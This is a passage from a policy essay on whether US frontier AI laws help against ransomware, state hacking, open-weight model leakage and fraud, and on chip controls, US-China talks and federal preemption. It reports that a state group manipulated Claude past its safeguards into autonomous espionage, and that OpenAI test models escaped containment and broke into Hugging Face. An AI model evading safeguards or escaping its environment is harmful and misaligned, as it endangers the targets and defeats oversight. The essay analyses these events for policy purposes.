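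The economist Paul Krugman is more doubtful. He relays a warning from the technology writer Azeem Azhar that requiring safety training will achieve less than people hope, because users can remove much of it fairly easily. That is a serious problem for models that people can download and alter, and a smaller one for models that stay on their developers' computers, though determined users sometimes get around those models' safeguards too.

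Developers can also give defenders access to a powerful model before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak, as Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* explains. In the first week of Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak that looks for flaws in open-source software, engineers found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits runs the project with OpenAI, so it is reporting on its own work. It acknowledges that the volunteers who maintain this software were already overstretched and that someone has to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms.

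The PHP audit shows that a head start over attackers is valuable, but only if people use it. PHP's developers had about two months to prepare a fix before most attackers knew there was anything to look for. Then the secret leaked, and Amazon detected an attempted attack four days before the flaws became public. Most owners of vulnerable servers still hadn't installed the fix a week after its release.

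Both companies set up these programs voluntarily. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to release a model in stages or to give defenders early access. If a developer promised either in its safety framework, the FRONTIER Act would require it to keep the promise, but a competitor could leave the promise out. A legislator who wanted frontier AI laws to do more about ransomware could start by requiring early access for defenders when a new model is much better at hacking than those already available.

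Incident reporting under these laws is much less relevant to ransomware and software flaws found by AI. Calif's discovery of the PHP flaws would not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, because authorized researchers were using the model as intended. Most ransomware attacks would not count either.

### What stays outside

An unusually large ransomware campaign could meet SB 53's legal definition of a catastrophe. Criminals used one cPanel flaw to lock 7,135 servers. The damage would have reached $1 billion if each victim had lost about $140,000, but actual losses were probably far smaller, since many of the victims were ordinary websites. Some thefts do exceed $1 billion. Reuters reported that hackers took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29. Such a theft or campaign would also have to meet the definition's other conditions, including the lack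 of human oversight.

Most ransomware attacks are much smaller, and many of them don't depend on a frontier model. Gangs can buy passwords, deceive employees or use flaws that have been public for years. Most of the vulnerable PHP servers in October were running a version whose regular updates had ended four years earlier. Imposing duties on AI developers will not make the owners of those servers install a fix. The Gentlemen built their control panel with Chinese models that anyone can download, so an American safety plan would not have stopped them.

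Frontier AI laws do not address most ransomware, as the argument from unsolved problems holds, but it would be wrong to treat ransomware as entirely separate from these laws. Nobody has the figures needed to calculate how much ransomware they could prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of attacks begin with a software flaw, gangs use a covered frontier model in a fifth of those, safeguards block half of these attempts, and half of the blocked gangs find another way in. The laws would then prevent 1.5% of attacks. If gangs came to use covered models in four-fifths of the attacks that begin with a software flaw, the laws would prevent 6%.

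Cutting ransom payments by 1.5% from their 2025 total would save about $12 million a year worldwide, plus whatever victims saved in repairs and lost business. The ransom savings alone would not justify the hypothetical rule costing $100 million a year, but they would add to its benefit.

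## State hacking and developers outside the law's reach

A ransomware gang can avoid a regulated model by downloading a Chinese one. A foreign government can do the same, steal an American model, or fund its own. Jared Whitley, a columnist who has worked in the Senate and the White House, drew the usual conclusion in Townhall in November 2026, writing that American guardrails "won't stop bad actors in China or elsewhere from pushing forward".

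A critic could also argue that an AI catastrophe might start in one country and spread to the rest, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the least careful developer with a capable model. Domestic laws apply mostly to companies that already take precautions, and if the laws slow those companies down, less careful ones begin to catch up. This futility argument is more serious than the one about scams because it concerns the harm that legislators want to prevent, so nobody can answer it by pointing to another law that covers the problem.

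But the argument treats hackers who ignore American law and developers who ignore it as the same problem. California's law can still affect a foreign spy who ignores it if he uses an American model, because the American company has to obey. How much of the danger is outside the law's reach therefore depends on where states get their models.

### Spies with ordinary accounts

Some state hackers have used American models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found and stopped an operation that misused Claude. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group manipulated Claude into spying on about 30 targets and stealing data with very little human involvement, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI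 for autonomous attacks* (2025).

GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards and began its campaign, but Anthropic could see what its model was doing and shut the campaign down. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because the evidence is in Anthropic's records.

No American frontier AI law was in force at the time, so none helped stop GTG-1002. A law could require similar monitoring by companies that would otherwise skip it. Current laws do so only indirectly, since monitoring for catastrophic cyberattacks may also catch spies. Quiet spying on 30 organizations would almost certainly not meet SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds, so Anthropic would not have to report a repeat of the campaign to California.

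Other attacks have followed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says AI-assisted attacks have also recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though some of those attackers may have been criminals.

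Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US military, argues that testing a model alone understates the danger, because the risk also depends on the model's tools and how freely it can act. If so, an intelligence agency can make up for a weaker model with better tools and skilled staff, which most criminals lack. A frontier AI law can make it harder for an agency to use the best American models, but the agency loses less from this than a gang of beginners would.

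### Stolen and copied models

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, and can remove the safeguards and run the model where its developer can't monitor it. Rules about safeguards are much less useful if developers don't also protect the weights. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they do this. An auditor can then check whether they do what they describe, although the requirement won't keep a thief out.

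A rival can also copy much of a model without stealing anything. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which it can collect through ordinary accounts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation leaves the weights on the original developer's computers, so on a natural reading the federal bill's duty to report stolen weights would not apply.

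The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so far behind American models at hacking. This would make sense if the American model had refused most hacking requests, because a distilled model can learn only from the answers it gets. Safeguards on an American model would then also limit the hacking ability of Chinese models distilled from it. This is speculative, but it would be a benefit abroad that the futility argument leaves out.

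### Models the laws don't cover

If a government uses an open-weight model or builds its own, American companies can't monitor its use or cut off its access. The futility argument is strongest here, although foreign developers are not always beyond the law. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so a Chinese developer with European customers has a reason to comply. But no regulator can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

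Part of the problem comes from the laws' compute thresholds rather than from disobedience. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of SB 53's threshold and also below the EU's. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. If Moonshot were based in San Francisco and had trained nothing larger, SB 53 would still not cover it. Legislators could close that gap by lowering the threshold, at least for developers within their reach.

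How much these open-weight models undermine the laws depends on how far they trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. The lag in hacking appears longer.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the new estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In an attack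 on a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

The latest estimate, from October 2026, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. He found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. He used Epoch AI's own hacking index, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean the lag has grown since July.

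The true lag could be longer than these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks, which developers can prepare for, with private ones, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's general index, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking.

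However, AISI did not tune the open-weight models for their best performance, and the models' safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied when asked again. The open-weight models were also cheaper. One attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

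An average lag also hides what open-weight models can already do. In October, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Hacktron had found that open-weight models could not adapt the PHP attack to new servers, so their ability varies with the task. If GLM-5.3 can do a task just as well as a frontier model, the frontier model's refusal to do it gives defenders no extra time.

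### From lag to leakage

For abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, the lag gives a rough estimate of leakage. Suppose that safeguards on closed models stop everyone from using a new hacking ability for harm, and that all the attackers switch as soon as an open-weight model has it. Suppose also that the ability would do the same damage every month until defenders had fixed the weaknesses it exploits. Then:

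leakage = 1 − (lag ÷ months for which the ability is dangerous)

| How long the ability is dangerous | Leakage with a 4-month lag | Leakage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 0% |
| 1 year | 67% | 42% |
| 2 years | 83% | 71% |
| 5 years | 93% | 88% |

The hypothetical rule that cost $100 million a year broke even at 80% leakage. With a four-month lag, it would be worth having if a new ability stayed dangerous for less than 20 months, and with a seven-month lag, for less than 35 months. So the same lag can make a law worthwhile or nearly useless, depending on how fast people repair their software.

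These percentages apply only to misuse, because making one developer safer doesn't shift accidents to another unless the law also changes how they compete. If accidents made up half of the risk in the example, 83% leakage for misuse would mean 42% leakage overall, and the rule would still have a net benefit of $0.19 billion a year.

The estimate overstates the law's benefit by assuming that safeguards work perfectly until open-weight models catch up, which GTG-1002 showed to be false. It also ignores secret models. A government that had built a model as good as the best American one would not have to wait. In other ways the estimate understates the benefit, because some attackers will not switch to open-weight models at once, and a new ability probably does the most damage early, before anyone has fixed the weaknesses it exploits.

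### What a few months are worth

Delay has some value even if nobody uses the time. If a new ability would add $50 million a month to hacking losses, a six-month delay would save $300 million. If one such ability appeared every year, the savings would easily justify the hypothetical rule's $100 million cost. If the ability added only $10 million a month, the delay would save $60 million, which alone would not justify the rule.

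Delaying a single catastrophe prevents little harm unless people use the extra time to stop it or prepare for it. For example, if a safeguard delays someone from releasing a dangerous virus with a model's help from June until December, others could use those months to develop vaccines, improve detection or find the people responsible.

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Defenders need that time more as those models improve. AISI built a new simulated network called Zero Energy, with better security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. AISI had turned off their safeguards, and no human defenders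 were fighting back. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so if the lag stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model would match it around March or April 2027. AISI cautions that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps made by frontier models.

Whether organizations will be ready by then is uncertain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guesses that work on patching the internet has sped up since October's run of serious flaws, and he sees the strain on security firms as a sign that the system is working. But most vulnerable PHP servers still lacked the fix a week after its release. A law that delays attackers would do more good if another law made organizations repair their systems.

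### Chip controls

A domestic law on developers does little about a government that trains its own model. To deal with that, the United States mainly limits the supply of advanced chips. American companies need a license to sell the best ones to China, and the most advanced chip currently eligible for one is Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

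Chinese companies have been able to get around these limits by renting chips in other countries. To prevent this, the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16, 2026 that requires chip sellers to get a license if a data center anywhere will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license, and officials will decide applications case by case.

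A developer that stayed just below the limit could still train a model the size of Kimi K2.5 within a year. At their rated speed, 750 H100s would match that model's training in about three months, though real training runs are much slower, perhaps by half or more. The same chips, also at their rated speed, would need about four years to perform the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 applies.

Enforcement has been another weakness. *US to curb China's access to AI chips (2026)* says the rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. One company under suspicion, Singapore-based Megaspeed, provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

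Whitley thinks the controls have backfired, because they pushed China to develop its own chips and sell them abroad. He notes that the Chinese company Huawei thanked the United States for the controls. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump made a similar point, telling reporters that if America doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes the opposite view, saying that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own supply, and that its chips were "probably many years behind".

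These views are compatible, since the controls could have encouraged Chinese chipmakers and still left Chinese AI developers short of computing power for years. To show that the controls backfired, Whitley would need to compare China's progress with what it would have achieved without them. China had made homegrown chips a national goal years earlier, so some of that progress would have come anyway. Bessent's evidence is also incomplete. If China's chips are years behind but its best open-weight models are only months behind, chips alone don't determine how good the models are. Rented computing power, distillation and more efficient training may all help explain the difference.

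Chip controls can make a frontier AI law more effective. If they lengthened the lag from four months to seven, leakage for an ability that stayed dangerous for two years would fall from 83% to 71%.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used export law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all its customers the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had concluded it could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time.

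The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export either model. The letter also covered "deemed" exports, the American legal term for giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The suspension had lasted 18 days.

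The episode suggests that governments have some power over foreign users. The US government cut them off from two of the world's most capable models within a day because it could give orders to the company that ran the models. But the order also cut off American hospitals, banks and security researchers that used them, and it did not affect open-weight models.

It also changes what a frontier AI law should be compared with. Without such a law, the government can still block a model, but with less explanation and less warning. Anthropic responded that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company that fears another sudden order has a selfish reason to want such a process, but its customers would also benefit.

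### Sanctions

Besides forbidding ransom payments, sanctions freeze the target's assets and cut it off from American business. This can seriously damage a foreign AI developer that needs customers, investors and banks abroad, but an intelligence officer with no foreign assets has much less to fear. The Commerce Department can also put companies on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before sending them American technology. The department has said it may use this list, along with import restrictions, if other countries tolerate evasion of the new chip rule.

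None of these tools would stop state hacking altogether. Chip controls make a model more expensive to build, while security duties make one harder to steal. Neither can replace the other, so a legislator who thinks foreign governments are the main danger has a reason to want both.

### The dialogue with China

In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular AI talks, which the White House named the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks were due to begin by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

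Bessent set out the American aims on November 10. He expected the two sides to share ways to test advanced models before release and to keep people in control of them, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

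After meeting Xi in Shenzhen the following week, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details. KJZZ called this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. These are statements of intent, and neither government has announced a way to check the other's compliance.

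Still, they weaken the assumption that China will never accept any limits. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a risk that both countries share, even as they compete. An AI system that escaped its developer's control in Shanghai would endanger the Chinese government first. China has much less reason to give up spying with AI, since it benefits from the spying and the harm falls on other countries. An agreement is therefore more likely to reduce accidents than to reduce state hacking.

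### Whether domestic rules help or hurt an agreement

Opponents of domestic rules argue that they make an agreement less likely. If American companies accept limits before China does, China benefits without making concessions and has less reason to make any. America might also lose its lead because of the limits, and Bessent calls that lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Koonin similarly warns that democracies would keep to international limits while authoritarian states cheated.

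How much this matters depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan barely shortens a four-month lead, so American negotiators would lose little they could have traded. However, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build the next one could use up half to three-quarters of that lead, and more if the waits added up from one model to the next. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depended on distilling American models, because slower progress at the frontier would then slow them down too. Legislators could also keep the strictest limits available for negotiation by making them take effect only once China accepted similar ones.

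Supporters of domestic rules reply that a country can't credibly ask others for precautions it doesn't require at home. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to use his country's G20 presidency next year to seek a global agreement, according to The Jakarta Post. Governments would find it easier to agree on a test if some had already tried it on their own companies. But a good example alone might not persuade a rival. The Montreal Protocol spread partly because countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions.

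The incident channel is a more practical argument for domestic rules. American officials can warn Beijing about a dangerous model only if they know about it themselves. Reports under SB 53 go to California, and a loss of control is reportable only once someone has been hurt. Until Congress passes a broader reporting duty like the FRONTIER Act's, Washington may have to depend on what companies choose to disclose, and it could warn China too late for China to do much.

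## Whether frontier AI rules take attention and resources from other problems

A frontier AI law could achieve its aims, despite the objections about foreign developers, and still be a mistake if it distracted from other problems and left people less protected from them. Several writers made this argument after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

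Klonick (2026), a law professor, makes the most careful case in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. She points out that OpenAI described its failure to contain its models as a sign of how powerful they were, so "the apology doubles as an advertisement." The day after the disclosure, two members of the House announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down. Klonick thinks a kill switch is a remedy for an all-powerful machine, whereas the real problem was that the company had disabled its own safeguards and set up its test badly. She also worries that a poor rule will last, as website cookie notices have, because replacing a rule is harder than writing one.

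Others think the public is being distracted from different problems. In the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Hiltzik names job losses and environmental damage from data centers. The technology writer Karl Bode says in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that coverage of doomsday hides the collapse of the agencies meant to protect the public. The AI critic Gary Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm, and complains in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn that investigators who concentrate on how the models behaved may end up making OpenAI's defense for it.

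Few of these complaints are arguments against regulating frontier developers. Klonick's argument is mostly about which frontier AI law to pass. She wants mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for internal testing, and liability for harm to third parties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced six days before her article, contains versions of the first two.

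Distraction counts against the law itself only if it deprives the public of some protection it would otherwise have had. That could happen if people stopped caring about other harms, if legislators or officials ran out of time for them, or if the law removed the legal power to deal with them.

### Public attention

The complaint is older than the Hugging Face incident. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why we shouldn't care about both.

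Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, all but 1,500 of them American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how serious they would be.

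If talk of extinction distracted people, those who read about it should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. In the first study, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second study, however, they thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest study, there was a small rise instead, which could easily have been chance. People in every group of that study also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

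These results are good evidence against a simple form of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. They are weaker evidence about whether newspapers and campaigns neglect other problems, because participants could rate every problem as more worrying, while an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The control group read nothing, so the experiments could not detect what readers lose when a story about extinction replaces one about scams. Participants also read the headlines once, in a survey, while the coverage in September 2026 went on for weeks.

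In a later study, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, and that people became more concerned about AI when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, since a message that fails to hold people's attention is unlikely to draw much of it away from other subjects. The study also suggests that advocates of frontier AI laws might persuade more people by talking about nearer harms, though that would be a problem if the laws did nothing about those harms.

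The November elections are a rougher test, at least of Hiltzik's example. They came less than two months after warnings about extinction filled the news. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and 56% in one exit poll said that data centers and AI strongly influenced how they voted for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters might have done even more without the talk of extinction, but it's at least as likely that fear of AI made them keener to stop data centers. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens others in this way.

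The evidence does not show that public attention is being crowded out, and the most direct test is evidence against it. Bode's version of the claim is untested, because the experiments did not measure whether people had noticed the state of their regulators.

### Legislators' time

A committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so work on frontier AI could displace work on other problems even if people worry about both. The natural test is to count the bills on fraud, cybersecurity and frontier AI in each session, and see whether the number on one topic falls when the number on another rises.

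Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports dozens of bills in Congress to regulate or promote AI. At least three deal with frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, and Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence. At least four deal with scams or deceptive chatbots, including the STOP Act on suspicious payments. None of these seven has become law, so the frontier AI bills can't have displaced the others by passing, though work on drafting them might have slowed the others.

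There is little sign that work on frontier AI rules has taken Congress's attention or resources from other problems. The Senate Aging Committee held its hearing on AI scams eight days after OpenAI's disclosure and six days after Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. The STOP Act passed the House Financial Services Committee with no votes against it. Congress divides its work among committees, and a committee that oversees banks has no particular reason to drop a banking bill because another committee is dealing with AI developers.

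That could change if Congress put all its AI work in one place. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI as of October. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Keeping the work dispersed would make frontier AI less likely to crowd out fraud in committee, but it would not reduce competition for floor time in the House and Senate, which every bill needs. Crowell & Moring's list of likely AI priorities for the new Congress includes frontier safety and cybersecurity but not consumer fraud. This gives the critics only limited support, because most fraud legislation isn't about AI and would not appear on such a list anyway.

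A frontier AI bill can also include measures that address other problems. An early version of the FRONTIER Act, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have extended a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information until fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also have had the Department of Homeland Security help organizations protect themselves against AI threats. Both measures might have helped potential victims of ransomware. But measures attached to a controversial bill can fail with it. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the draft's override of state laws a "non-starter".

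State legislatures have passed far more. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The count dates from November 2025, when California's SB 53 was the only American frontier AI law, so at least 130 of the 131 were about something else. CCIA opposes many such bills and wants the number to look large. The count also doesn't separate fraud from other subjects, but it strongly suggests that fear of catastrophe had not taken over the states' work on AI.

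California should be the best place to look for evidence that frontier AI bills displace other legislation. The state still passed other AI laws during the long fight over SB 1047 in 2024, and Newsom signed more than a dozen of them in the month before he vetoed that bill. It is harder to tell whether the fight stopped any others from passing. The veto doesn't settle this, because the legislature had already spent its time on the bill. Researchers would need to compare 2024 with sessions that had no major frontier bill, and to account for the growing number of AI bills of every kind.

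The evidence here doesn't show that frontier AI bills take legislative time from other problems, and nobody has tested this properly. Frontier AI bills and fraud bills can advance at the same time, but we can't tell how many fraud bills would have passed if legislators had ignored frontier AI. These counts don't suggest an effect near the 44% break-even point in the earlier invented example, but they are too crude to rule one out.

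### Agencies and investigators

Bode is right that some of the relevant agencies have become weaker. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, lost roughly a third of its staff in the first half of 2025. That July, Congress cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding cap by nearly half. The FTC is designed to have five members, but its July 2026 vote on a policy statement about AI was 2 to 0.

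The cuts at CISA and the bureau came before the first American frontier AI law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, so such laws can't have caused them. Repealing those laws would not restore what the agencies lost. A critic who thinks nobody is protecting pensioners has a strong case for funding the agencies meant to protect them, however AI developers are regulated.

New AI duties could still strain a small staff. The FTC handles consumer fraud and is also investigating the Hugging Face incident. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee and by attorneys general from several states, some acting together and others, such as Florida's and Alabama's, acting alone. Attorneys general also prosecute scammers, so investigating OpenAI may well leave them less time for fraud cases.

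However, this work arose without a federal frontier AI law. The officials are using existing powers and would have had to investigate such a break-in anyway. A law that required prompt reports and outside audits might save them time by giving them evidence they now have to subpoena, but it might also give them a long list of plans to check.

Whether frontier AI rules take resources from other problems depends largely on who enforces them and whether legislators fund the enforcement. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, as saying that without federal workers to enforce the June draft, "it's just words on paper". An unfunded law would either go unenforced, as Branch fears, or take staff from other work. The FRONTIER Act gives enforcement to the Commerce Department, which doesn't pursue phone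 scammers, while California and New York rely on their attorneys general, who do. Crowding out is therefore more plausible in the states, where one office may have to choose between pursuing a developer's late report and a phone scam. This hasn't been tested, but an attorney general could settle the matter for one state by publishing how many hours the fraud unit lost to AI cases.

### Federal override of state laws

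A frontier AI law could also weaken other protections directly. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are called preemption. If Congress passed a law about catastrophes that also blocked state fraud laws, older people could lose protection in exchange for a law that wasn't meant to help them. Because fraud does so much harm, even a modest loss of protection could outweigh the federal law's benefit.

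The main proposals have become steadily narrower:

| Proposal | State laws it would block |
|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most state AI laws, for 10 years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Rules on the development of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline | Only rules that protect people less than the federal ones |

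The first of these was not a frontier AI law, and the Senate removed it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The Trump administration then tried other methods. An executive order of December 2025 created the task force that sues states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's on AI discrimination where the two conflict. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replies that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law this way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the year's attempts.

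These attempts to override state laws included no new duties for frontier developers, so state protections would be at risk even if nobody had proposed a frontier AI law. A fair comparison has to include the chance that Congress overrides state laws and gives the public nothing in return.

The critics can point to the June draft, which Trahan's office said would have overridden California's law on disclosing training data. That law, which xAI is fighting in court, is not about catastrophes. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft gives up present and future state protections for children, consumers and civil rights "for nothing in return". But the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would have left alone the state laws on chatbots, deepfake pornography and AI in advertising. Haworth's worry about future laws is harder to dismiss, because a court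 could read a ban on regulating "development" broadly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" and that even a temporary ban is therefore too long.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced is much more carefully drafted. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the three areas listed in the table. Other clauses preserve general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases.

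Under Section 9(b) of the federal bill, a state could still prosecute someone who cloned a voice to defraud a grandmother, because fraud statutes apply to everyone. It could probably still require companies to get consent before cloning someone's voice, since that is not a rule about risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. But if a state ordered AI developers to report every large scam they found on their systems, that might count as a new duty to report incidents. Section 9(b) could then block the order, even though the bill has no rules on ordinary scams. This loss would be small compared with the one Haworth warns of, but the blocked measure could have helped banks and police.

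The override could also weaken protection against catastrophe. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a first reaction before analyzing the bill in detail. He noted that the override was permanent and that enforcement would depend on an under secretary of commerce. If that official did nothing, the states could not step in. He was reluctant to accept these terms without getting a lot in return.

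In November, Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who sponsors the bill with Obernolte, published an outline of a different approach, in which federal law would set a minimum and states could demand more. This would remove most of the danger, though she has not released the full text. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "more protective". A state duty to report scams protects people from a harm the federal bill doesn't cover, so it isn't obvious how a judge would compare the two.

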